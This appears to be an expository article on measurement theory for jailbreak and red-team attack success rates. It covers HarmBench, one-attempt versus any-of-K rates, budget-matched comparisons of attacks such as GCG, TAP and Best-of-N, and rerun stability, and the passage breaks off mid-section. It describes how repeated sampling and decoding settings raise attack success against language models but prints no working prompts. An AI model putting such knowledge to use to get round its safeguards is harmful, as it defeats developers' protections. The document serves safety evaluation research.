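# Do Jailbreak and Red-Team Success Rates Measure a Stable Property of an AI Model?

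## What an attack success rate is, and what it would take to be a property of the model

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with malware or a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's user. In indirect prompt injection, a different kind of attack, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or an email for the model to read.

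Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. AI developers adopted the practice from the military and cybersecurity (*Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, 2025), and the term's meaning broadened in the process. *What is red teaming?*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it as a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure, but acknowledges that the field lacks clarity about the term. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reached much the same conclusion after surveying industry cases and the research literature. Microsoft's red team uses a narrower definition in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025): emulating real attacks on whole systems, which is meant to go beyond safety benchmarks for the model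 alone. By that standard, many percentages reported as red-team results are benchmark results.

At first, red teaming mostly produced examples. Testers looked for prompts that worked and wrote them up, and developers tried to fix the fault. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this an "existence proof", meaning that one transcript is enough to establish that a failure can happen. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing, highlights two efforts from 2022 that expanded this work. Ganguli and colleagues scaled up red teaming by people, and Perez and colleagues had language models write the attacks. Programs also took over much of the work of judging whether attacks succeeded. With software both writing and judging attacks, a tester can run thousands of trials and count the successes. People now use the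 resulting percentage, the attack success rate, to argue that one model is safer than another or that a fix has worked. Calculating this percentage requires someone to choose a denominator, which a single example does not need.

### One test from start to finish

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) laid out a procedure that many later tests resemble, though the models it tested are long out of date.

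The test starts from a list of base requests, which are harmful requests that no attack has yet changed. A typical example is a request for help setting up a phishing website. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 510, using the usage policies of four AI companies as a guide, and tried to leave out anything that many people would ask for innocent reasons, such as code for encrypting files. So before running any model, the tester has already chosen which harms to include, in what proportions, and where to draw the line between harmful and merely sensitive requests.

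The next component is the attack library, the collection of methods or prompts that the test applies to the base requests. Each attack turns a request into one or more new prompts. People write some attacks as fixed templates, language models generate others, and automated searches find still others. The tester decides which attacks to include, how much computing time each one gets, and whether to tune them on the target model or carry them over from another model. Many tests also send the unaltered base requests as a baseline.

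The target model then responds. It usually picks each next word partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. Mazeika and colleagues removed this randomness by using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next word. Other testers keep the randomness and sample several responses to each request, up to an attempt budget, K. Testers also have to set the maximum response length and the system prompt, which is the set of instructions that a developer or app designer places ahead of the user's text. A larger choice is whether to test the bare model or the deployed system, with its filters, account controls and monitoring.

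A grader, which many papers call a "judge", marks each response as a success or a failure. The grader may be a person, a keyword rule, a classifier or another language model, and it can be wrong. Even a perfect grader needs a criterion for success, and the tester chooses it. Mazeika and colleagues count a response as a success if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the malware it wrote does not run, because they wanted to separate a model's willingness from its competence. A tester concerned with actual damage could reasonably require working code, and would then report an equal or lower success rate from the same responses.

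Last, the tester adds up the marks. For a single base request $y$, the *HarmBench* formula is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here $g$ is the attack method, which turns the request into $N$ prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$. The target model's response to prompt $x_i$ is $f_T(x_i)$, which is $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The grader $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of prompts that worked, and averaging this share over all the requests gives a headline figure.

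When each request is sampled several times, the success rate depends on how the responses are combined. The one-attempt rate is the probability that a single response to a request is a success, averaged over requests. The any-of-K rate is the share of requests for which at least one of K responses is a success. Suppose 100 requests get ten responses each, and 50 of the 1,000 responses are successes. The estimated one-attempt rate is 5%, but the any-of-ten rate can be anywhere from 5%, if all the successes fall on the same five requests, to 50%, if they fall on 50 different requests. Papers call both quantities the "attack success rate", and Chouldechova and colleagues complain that many papers do not make clear which one they computed.

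Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers. Official guidance is still at an early stage. The consultation notice for NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments until March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes red-team testing from its scope.

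### Reliability and validity

People who design psychological and educational tests have argued about such scores for decades, and most of their vocabulary applies here. Reliability is how consistent a score is across repeated measurements, and validity is how well it measures what people take it to measure.

| Term | Meaning | Example from jailbreak testing |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | The same test on the same model gives the same score again | A lab reruns its 400 attack prompts a week later and gets 12% both times |
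| Parallel-forms reliability | Two versions of a test, built to one plan, give the same score | A colleague writes 400 fresh prompts to the same rules and also gets 12% |
| Agreement between graders | Different graders mark the same responses alike | Two people and a classifier read 500 responses and flag the same ones |
| Content validity | The items represent the domain they stand for | A test of "dangerous requests" contains requests that really are dangerous, across the range of dangers it names |
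| Convergent validity | Different tests of the same property agree | Two benchmarks from separate teams put ten models in the same order |
| Criterion validity | The score predicts an outcome that matters outside the test | Models with higher scores turn out to suffer more misuse after release |
| Construct validity | The score reflects the named property and not something else | A low score comes from resistance to attack, and not from a habit of refusing every sensitive question, harmless ones included |

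Construct validity is the broadest of these. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists six aspects of it that the psychologist Samuel Messick distinguished, including content, the prediction of outside criteria, and whether a score generalises to other populations, settings and tasks. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) also draws on Messick to argue that the inference someone draws from a score needs validating, rather than the test itself. The same 12% jailbreak success rate might be decent evidence that last month's patch worked but poor evidence that the model is fit for release. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) observes that AI evaluators have paid little attention to construct validity. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that every evaluator should think first about predictive validity, a form of criterion validity, because safety work is mainly about prediction.

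A test can give consistent results without measuring what it is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine one that counts a response as unsafe whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". Graders would agree perfectly and the score might well be repeatable, but it would have nothing to do with safety. Greedy decoding can also make results more consistent, since a model that always picks the most likely word will tend to repeat itself, but this doesn't show how it would respond to a slightly different prompt. Running more trials reduces the random variation in a score but not its bias. However, a score that varies widely from one run to the next cannot be a good measure of anything that stayed the same between runs.

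### Three readings of one percentage

Suppose a developer publishes an attack success rate of 12% for a new model. What has the reader learned?

The boldest answer is that 12% expresses a fixed trait, a fact about the model alone. In its crude form this would mean that every competent test should return 12%, which nobody ought to expect, because some attacks are stronger than others. Stanford AIMS Lab sets out a better version, which it borrows from the theory of exam questions. Each model $j$ has a robustness $\theta_j$, each attack $i$ has a strength $\beta_i$, and the chance that the model resists depends on the gap between the two:

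$$P(\text{resist})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

The factor $\alpha_i$, which is positive for any useful attack, expresses how sharply that attack separates robust models from weak ones. Under this formula, percentages change with the choice of attacks but $\theta_j$ does not, and a model with a higher $\theta_j$ should do better on any set of attacks, apart from chance. This makes the fixed-trait reading testable. It gains support if models keep their order when testers change the attack library, the wording, the grader or the whole benchmark, and loses support if two models swap places by more than chance allows. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) applies the same standard to personality tests for chatbots, where a profile that comes from a trait recurs across items, framings and tasks.

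A more cautious reader takes the 12% as a disposition relative to stated conditions. Philosophers use "disposition" for properties such as fragility. On the traditional account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, calling a vase fragile implies that it would shatter or crack if someone dropped or knocked it. The word "fragile" doesn't state those conditions, and "vulnerable to jailbreaks" doesn't state its conditions either. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to specify them in a written threat model that defines what counts as success, which goals attackers have, and what resources and information they work with. The score then estimates one precisely defined quantity, its estimand. This reading would gain support if separate teams got similar scores under the same conditions, and if changing the conditions moved the score regularly enough that a result at one setting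 helped predict the next. Models' rankings may change from one set of conditions to another without counting against this reading.

Or the 12% may record only that, on certain days, 48 of 400 prompts succeeded against one version of one model. Chouldechova and colleagues call such statements descriptive, as distinct from inferential claims, which extend beyond the cases tested, and evaluative claims, such as that one system is safer than another. If the tester counted correctly, the descriptive statement is true whichever reading of the 12% is right. It would be all the tester could report if reruns under conditions kept as similar as possible varied more than sampling explains, or if a stray space in the prompt changed the score as much as switching models did. Even then, the developer could learn from the transcripts of the 48 successful attacks.

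Another argument holds that the fixed-trait reading is mistaken in principle. In Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that what makes a phishing email malicious is the linked page, which the model never sees. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They hold that, with a few exceptions such as child sexual abuse material, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without naming a context. This seems right about safety, but it does not settle what an attack success rate is. A model's readiness to comply with a given set of requests could be stable and still be a poor guide to harm, so the argument bears more on criterion validity than on reliability. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, defends a different point, that the model is sometimes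 the sensible place to put a safeguard.

A property can be real and still depend on conditions, as the strength of steel depends on temperature. Japanese rules of 1969 required that structural steel stay at or below 350 °C, where engineers estimated that conventional steel kept about two-thirds of its specified room-temperature strength, according to an industry review, *Nb microalloyed fire resistant construction steels recent progress*. Newer fire-resistant steels are guaranteed to keep that same fraction at 600 °C. Two beams that are equally strong at room temperature can therefore differ greatly in a fire, so an engineer who asks how strong they are has to specify the temperature. The engineer also has to specify what counts as failure, because at high temperatures the measured strength depends heavily on how much permanent stretch the definition allows. In a jailbreak test, the grader's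 criterion plays the same role as that definition.

The comparison with fire testing makes jailbreak testing look more standardized than it is. One laboratory can heat a furnace to 600 °C, and another can do the same ten years later. An attack library has no agreed scale of severity, and people keep inventing attacks that are not in it. A human attacker, unlike a fire, also changes approach when the first one fails.

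## Theory of measurement: which probability a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people who compare attack success rates often compare estimates of different quantities, and they illustrate the mistake with a clinical trial similar to this one. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, against 40% of those on the standard treatment. The researchers care about future patients, so they treat the two percentages as estimates of survival probabilities in a wider population. If the 65% were actually survival after two years and the 40% survival after three, the comparison would be invalid, however many patients had taken part.

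### From a threat model to an estimand

Their remedy starts with the written threat model, which they break into three parts, $\mathcal{M}=(s,\mathcal{D},\mathcal{C})$.

The success criterion, $s$, equals 1 if a response to a harmful request really is behaviour the developer wants to prevent, and 0 otherwise. Chouldechova and colleagues call it an "oracle" because testers can rarely consult it. Where a company's usage policy defines the harm, the nearest equivalent is an expert's ruling on whether the response broke the policy. The goal distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, describes which harmful requests attackers make and how often. The conditions, $\mathcal{C}$, cover the attackers' resources, information and constraints, such as whether they can tune an attack on the target model.

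An actual test has only stand-ins for these. A grader takes the place of $s$, and a finite list of base requests takes the place of $\mathcal{D}$. The resulting rate is an estimate of what Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability. This probability is the estimand, and for a single response it is

$$\alpha=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[s(L(P);P)=1\big]$$

where $P$ is a request drawn from the goal distribution and $L(P)$ is the target system's response to it.

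Two success rates can support a claim about which system is safer if they meet two requirements. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands are worth comparing for the claim being made. Comparing a two-year survival rate with a three-year one fails this requirement. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately estimates its own estimand. A test fails this second requirement if many of its "harmful" requests are harmless, or if its grader makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

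Coherence can easily fail when testers compare types of harm. A model that complies with 40% of requests about adult content and 10% of requests about hate speech is not necessarily weaker on adult content, because the adult-content requests may be easier to get answered. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this comparison to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in the other. They think it would make sense if both sets of requests matched what users of a deployed system actually ask. Outside testers seldom have that information, so they have to stipulate $\mathcal{D}$, and their estimates are only as relevant as that choice.

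*AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, an earlier workshop paper by the same group (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), concluded that people generally should not compare success rates across time, settings or systems. The later paper sets out when they can, which is more useful and easier to defend.

### One attempt and many attempts

The number of attempts is the clearest case of one name covering several estimands. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a single response to request $i$ is a success. If attempts are independent and $p_i$ stays the same, all $K$ of them fail with probability $(1-p_i)^K$. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

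$$1-(1-p_i)^K$$

If $p_i=0.01$, the probability of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and about 98% for 400, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. The model's probability of complying on each attempt remains 1%.

Averaging over $n$ requests gives the two rates that papers most often report:

$$\text{one-attempt rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\qquad\qquad \text{any-of-}K\text{ rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^K\Big]$$

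The one-attempt rate depends only on the average of the $p_i$. The any-of-K rate also depends on how they are spread over the requests, and this can change which of two models looks safer. Take three imaginary models:

| | One attempt | Any of 3 | Any of 10 | Any of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: $p=0.05$ on every request | 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% |
| Model B: $p=0.5$ on 10% of requests, 0 on the rest | 5% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
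| Model C: $p=1$ on 10% of requests, 0 on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

At one attempt, Model C's success rate is twice Model A's. Model A's rate is higher by the third attempt, and at fifty attempts it is about 92% while Model C's is 10%, although neither model has changed. Models A and B have identical one-attempt rates but are 82 points apart at fifty attempts, because A is vulnerable to every request and B to only a tenth of them. If attempts are independent, the any-of-K rate for a given one-attempt rate is highest when every request has the same $p$. Putting an average rate into the formula for a single request therefore gives an upper bound, and the true any-of-K rate may be far below it.

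Whether Model A or Model C is safer depends on the threat model. If each user asks once and the developer wants few harmful responses overall, A is better. If attackers can retry fifty times without losing their accounts, C is much better. An attacker might also want a prompt that works every time. For this case, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a score in *The Great Pretender* that counts a prompt only if all $k$ evaluations of it are successes. With $k=10$, Model A would score practically zero and Model C would still score 10%. In their experiments, rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points between $k=1$ and $k=10$, which they attribute to randomness in the grader. The three attacks they ranked kept their order, however, so changing the estimand does not always change a ranking.

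If a success rate measured a fixed trait, with a single robustness value for each model as in the exam-question formula, the more robust model would have the lower $p$ on every request under a given attack, and therefore the lower any-of-K rate at every $K$. Models A and C in the example can swap places only because each is weaker on some requests. So if two real models changed order as the budget grew, by more than chance allows, a single robustness number for each model could not describe their results.

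Published figures suggest that real systems fall somewhere between A and C. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, ran each attack four times. Attacks compromised 46.0% of cases in a single run and 55.0% in at least one of four. If every case had carried the same 46% risk, the second figure would have been about 91%. The failures evidently recur in the same cases, much as in Model C. However, the figures pool several AI models, and differences between those models must explain some of this pattern.

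Results from tests of indirect prompt injection are more mixed. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The equal-risk ceilings are about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. Opus 4.5 was therefore close to Model A at ten attempts but far below it at a hundred, either because some scenarios were much harder to break or because later attempts resembled earlier ones that had failed.

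That second possibility matters because the formula assumes that attempts are independent. Under greedy decoding, fifty copies of one prompt should all give the same response, so the any-of-fifty rate would equal the one-attempt rate. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that a curve of success against attempts describes a particular way of generating attacks and a particular grader, and "is not a model-only property".

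The curve can still be regular enough to predict. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains its usual shape. For any single request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows. Averaged over many requests, it often shrinks much more slowly, as a power of $K$, because the requests with very small $p_i$ hold out longest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method. They assume that the $p_i$ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. For large $K$ this gives

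$$\text{any-of-}K\text{ rate}\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,K^{-a}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. A small $a$ means that many requests have a $p_i$ close to zero, so the rate climbs slowly.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 requests from *HarmBench*, with three attacks, two models and two graders. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the any-of-1,000 rate, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The obvious alternative puts each request's observed success rate into the formula, so it treats a request that failed all 100 times as one that can never succeed. Its predictions were off by 12.0 points.

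A result at one budget helped to predict the result at another, which is decent evidence for the more cautious reading that a success rate expresses a disposition under stated conditions. It does not similarly support the fixed-trait reading. Feng and colleagues describe the fitted values of $a$ and $b$ as properties of the request set and the testing pipeline, "not universal constants".

### A published comparison and a rerun

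The main case study in Chouldechova and colleagues is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. It proposed an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks each word. Huang and colleagues compared this attack with GCG, an established attack that automatically searches for text to add to the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, they reported success rates of 89% for their attack and 31% for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

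The two figures came from different procedures. For their own method, Huang's team drew eight responses under each of 49 decoding settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the grader. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of search and drew one response to the final prompt. So the 89% is close to the rate at which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% is the success rate for a single response. A request with only a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Huang's method may still be better, but this comparison cannot establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given GCG 392 tries, using prompts from different steps of its search.

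They then reran the experiment to separate the effect of the settings from that of the extra tries. They drew 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under each setting, so they could calculate both rates from the same responses. They also added two temperatures above the original range (temperature is the main control on randomness).

For the 13B model, the one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate climbed as the settings became more random. At higher temperatures, many requests that had usually succeeded did so less often, and many that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average one-attempt rate. But because the any-of-49 rate requires only one success, moving a request from 0% to a few percent raises it much more than moving another from 90% to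 70% lowers it. More randomness therefore made Llama 2 less like the imaginary Model C and more like the imaginary Model A.

The finding partly contradicts Huang's claim that some decoding settings make models more vulnerable. The finding doesn't hold equally for every model, since the one-attempt rate of the smaller 7B chat model rose with temperature. Both models also date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but the arithmetic applies to any model that samples its responses.

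A further experiment tested how much of a jailbreak's reported success comes from the jailbreak itself. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 methods on 160 requests, giving each method about 50 tries per request but the unmodified requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 to each of the same unmodified requests, at a temperature of 2.0 (their main text names the 7B chat model, but an appendix mentions the 13B one). At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 88% on the 7B model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The graders differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a new attack that reports an any-of-$K$ rate should still beat plain repetition with the same $K$.

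Some of the 160 requests behind the 83% are not clearly harmful, and a temperature of 2.0 produces a lot of nonsense, which a grader may mistake for compliance. Nguyen and colleagues later ran a similar test at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, sending each of 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times. With one response per request, none succeeded under any of their three graders. With 100 responses, the success rate was 100% under a keyword rule, 80% under the classifier from Huang's study, and 50% under a language model with stricter instructions. An informal check by hand put it at about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues used Huang's classifier for their 83%, so that figure is probably too high, but repetition raised the success rate even under the strictest of these checks.

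Repeated attempts give the attacker more chances to succeed, but they also give the grader more chances to record a false success, so a grader that looks accurate on single responses can still inflate the success rate. If a grader marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and these errors are independent, a completely robust model tested 50 times per request will appear to fail on $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39.5%, of requests.

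Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that none of this affects red teaming meant only to show that a failure is possible. One genuine transcript of the failure shows that, whether it took one attempt or 392 to produce.

### Would matched protocols be enough?

Testers can avoid the mistake in the 89% and 31% comparison by following a shared protocol that gives every attack and every model the same number of attempts.

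He, Wen and colleagues (2026) put this into practice in *Fair ASR* by running 11 attacks on five models, counting every call to the target model and allowing at most 100 calls per request. The ranking of attacks depended on the budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, the TAP attack had a higher success rate than the Best-of-N attack at five calls (60.5% to 43.5%) but a lower one at 100 (91.5% to 96.0%). Feng and colleagues found a similar crossover on GPT-4.1-mini, where one attack started behind another, overtook it by the fifteenth attempt, and led by about 93% to 75% at 1,000. Both comparisons are fair at every budget. Fixing $K$ at five or 100 therefore selects one of several fair results, and only a view about how many attempts real attackers get can justify that choice.

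These crossovers are between attacks on a single model. He and colleagues also found that the ranking of two models can depend on the attack, which matters more for judging model safety. Under Best-of-N, the success rate was 54.5% against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 71.0% against its open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Under TAP, with the same budget, requests and grader, the rates were 85.0% and 22.5%. Best-of-N was something of an exception, since gpt-oss-120b had the lower rate under nine of the 11 attacks and the two models were practically level under another. But a tester who used only Best-of-N would have concluded that GPT-4o was safer, even though the protocol was matched.

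It is also unclear what testers should hold equal when comparing attacks. Some attacks make few calls to the target model but many to a helper model that rewrites prompts, so two attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can involve very different amounts of effort. When Nguyen and colleagues limited two attacks on the Vicuna model to five responses each, a 32-point lead for one became a 50-point lead for the other. But to meet the limit they had to cut one attack from five parallel searches to one, which changed the attack as well as its budget. Attacks with adjustable settings raise the same problem. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tried one attack on Mistral-7B with three templates. The best template succeeded on 69% of requests and at least one of the three succeeded on 88%, and a paper could report either figure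 as the attack's success rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues go further and argue that using the same procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. The same test can measure different things in two models. If a developer has trained a new model on the benchmark's requests, for example, a lower score no longer means what it meant for the old model. Different procedures can also estimate the same quantity. Comparing toxic speech in English and French, for instance, requires one definition of toxicity but different test materials for each language.

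Attempt budgets offer a simpler example of the second point. Suppose one laboratory draws ten responses per request and another draws 100. Their any-of-K rates are not comparable as published. But if the second laboratory kept a count $c$ of successes for each request out of its $n=100$ responses, it can estimate that request's any-of-ten probability as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{10}\bigg/\binom{n}{10}$$

which is the chance that a random ten of the 100 responses include a success. A request with two successes in 100 contributes about 19%. With these counts the laboratories can compare results even though their protocols differed, provided that the requests, attacks and success criteria support the comparison.

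Developers mostly publish aggregate success rates, and they aggregate them differently. VentureBeat compared what four companies had released on prompt injection by mid-2026. Anthropic gave success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 at one, ten and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at one and 200 attempts in its coding and computer-use tests. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on an internal test of known attacks, with no breakdown by number of attempts. A single score can leave out large differences between settings and numbers of attempts. According to VentureBeat, an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 found that attacks in a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, while all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment.

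## Experiments that run the same test again

A tester who has fixed the threat model, the attempt budget and the grader can still get a different success rate a week later. Rerunning the test is the obvious way to check for this, but the overall rate may hardly change even when many individual requests switch between refused and answered.

### One request, twenty responses

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) and five random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so a new seed should change only the random choices. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

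Larsen scores each request with a stability index, the share of its 20 responses that received the most common label:

$$\mathrm{SSI}=\frac{\max_c n_c}{20}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of responses with label $c$. A score of 1 means that all 20 responses got the same label. The models' average scores ranged from 0.938 to 0.965, and 6.7% to 12.0% of requests scored below 0.8, Larsen's threshold for calling a request unstable. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests "flipped", meaning that at least one of the 20 responses got a different label from the rest.

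| Requests that flip | Temperature 0 (5 responses) | 0.3 (5) | 0.7 (5) | 1.0 (5) | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The flip rate, like an any-of-K rate, rises with the number of responses drawn, so the reported range of 18% to 28% is partly a result of drawing 20 responses.

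A more useful figure for testers is how often a single response gets the same label as the majority of all 20. For Llama 3.1 8B, the only model on which Larsen ran this analysis, the two matched 92.5% of the time. When Larsen held the temperature fixed and took the majority over the five seeds, they matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. So a tester who draws one response per request will mislabel a modest share of requests, and more of them at high temperatures.

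These results come from base requests with no attack applied, and attacked prompts may be more or less stable. Stability also varied widely by category. Requests for copyrighted text had a mean stability index of 0.57, against 0.86 for hacking and 0.99 for self-harm (Larsen assigned these categories by keyword). Models complied with the copyright requests 46% of the time, so they may not consistently classify reproducing a song lyric as harmful. This inconsistency is real, but it is weak evidence that refusals of weapons requests are equally unstable.

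Using three labels instead of two also produces more flips. Many tests record only success or failure. When Larsen merged the three labels into two, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counted as success, and to 11.4% if it counted as refusal.

Some flips occurred at temperature 0, even though greedy decoding is supposed to give the same response every time. Small rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and everything after that word may then differ. Llama gave identical text under all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. The grader also gave mixed labels to nine of the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 repeated itself exactly, so the grader caused at least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0. The true number is probably higher, because this check works only where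 the responses match exactly.

### The total is steadier than its parts

Larsen warns that evaluators who use different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This can happen with a single request, but it is much less likely with the success rate over the whole set, because some requests change from failure to success while others change from success to failure, and these changes partly cancel out.

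Suppose a test has 100 requests, draws one response to each, and finds a success rate of 20%. The usual binomial formula gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2\times0.8/100}$, or 4 percentage points. This is the typical size of the random error if the 100 requests are a random draw from a larger population, and if the next tester would draw 100 new ones. A tester who reruns the same 100 requests should usually see less variation. How much less depends on how the success probabilities are spread:

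| Imaginary set of 100 requests | Expected success rate | Standard error, same requests again | Standard error, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 always succeed, 80 never do | 20% | 0 points | 4 points |
| 10 always succeed, 20 succeed half the time, 70 never do | 20% | 2.2 points | 4 points |
| Every request succeeds 20% of the time | 20% | 4 points | 4 points |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation from answering the same questions again prediction noise, and the variation from having drawn these questions and not others data noise. Their variances add up to the total. For $n$ requests with one response each, success probabilities $p$ and an average probability of $\mu$,

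$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}=\frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{n}$$

where the first term on the right is the prediction noise and the second is the data noise. In the middle row of the table, they contribute 5 and 11 of the 16 squared points. More responses per request reduce only the first term, so this tester could sample each request a thousand times and still have a standard error of 3.3 points for the wider population.

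The error that matters depends on the claim. A developer checking whether a patch helped on these 100 requests can ignore the data noise, but anyone generalising to harmful requests of this kind has to include it. The binomial figure may even be too low for that purpose, because people write benchmark requests by hand rather than sampling them at random.

The middle row also shows how flips cancel. Between two runs, ten requests would change outcome on average, but the success rate would typically move by only two or three points. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) found the same pattern in real models. Many open models come with a template that inserts today's date into the system prompt, so an unchanged test sends slightly different text when rerun on another day. The study varied only this date in six models on four benchmarks of ordinary skills such as mathematics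 and coding. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of the items switched between right and wrong, but the score moved by a median of only 2.3 points. Each test had 96 items, so about six of them switched. If each switch were equally likely to go either way, the average net change would be about two items, or two points, which is close to the observed 2.3.

By the same reasoning, changing the seed could have moved the totals in Larsen's experiment only slightly. For Llama, 27.3% of requests flipped. Even if each of those requests had a 50% chance of success on every try, the least stable case possible, and the others never changed, the success rate over 876 requests would have a standard error of only 0.9 points.

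But flips do not always cancel out. When Zahran and colleagues searched for the most disruptive dates within those three years, one model's accuracy on one benchmark ranged from 49% to 73%. A change that pushes many items in the same direction creates a bias that a larger test will not remove. Fixing the date is easy, but none of the eleven evaluation packages they audited does so by default. When they held the date and every other setting constant, their reruns matched byte for byte.

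Retesting only prompts that have already worked can exaggerate how much a model's vulnerability has changed. Zahran and colleagues took 786 jailbreak prompts that had succeeded against Llama 3.2 3B on one date. On that date, all 786 succeeded again. On eight other dates, between 68% and 85% of them did. More than half failed on at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5% failed on all of them. Every prompt had started as a success, so a new date could only lower the count, whereas an unselected set would also have contained failures that turned into successes. Developers who check a patch by retrying only the prompts that broke the old version should likewise expect some apparent improvement even if the patch does nothing.

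A stable total can also hide rare failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared a shallow test of about 90 prompts, with three responses per prompt at temperature 0, with a deeper test of the same prompts, with more responses per prompt at temperatures up to 0.8. Models with similar scores in the shallow test had substantially different failure rates in the deeper one. But the deeper test also changed the temperature and counted gibberish as a failure, so the extra responses may not explain the whole difference.

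### Rerunning an automated search

The experiments so far used prompts that were fixed in advance. Much automated red teaming instead uses a search, in which a program uses the response to each prompt to choose the next one.

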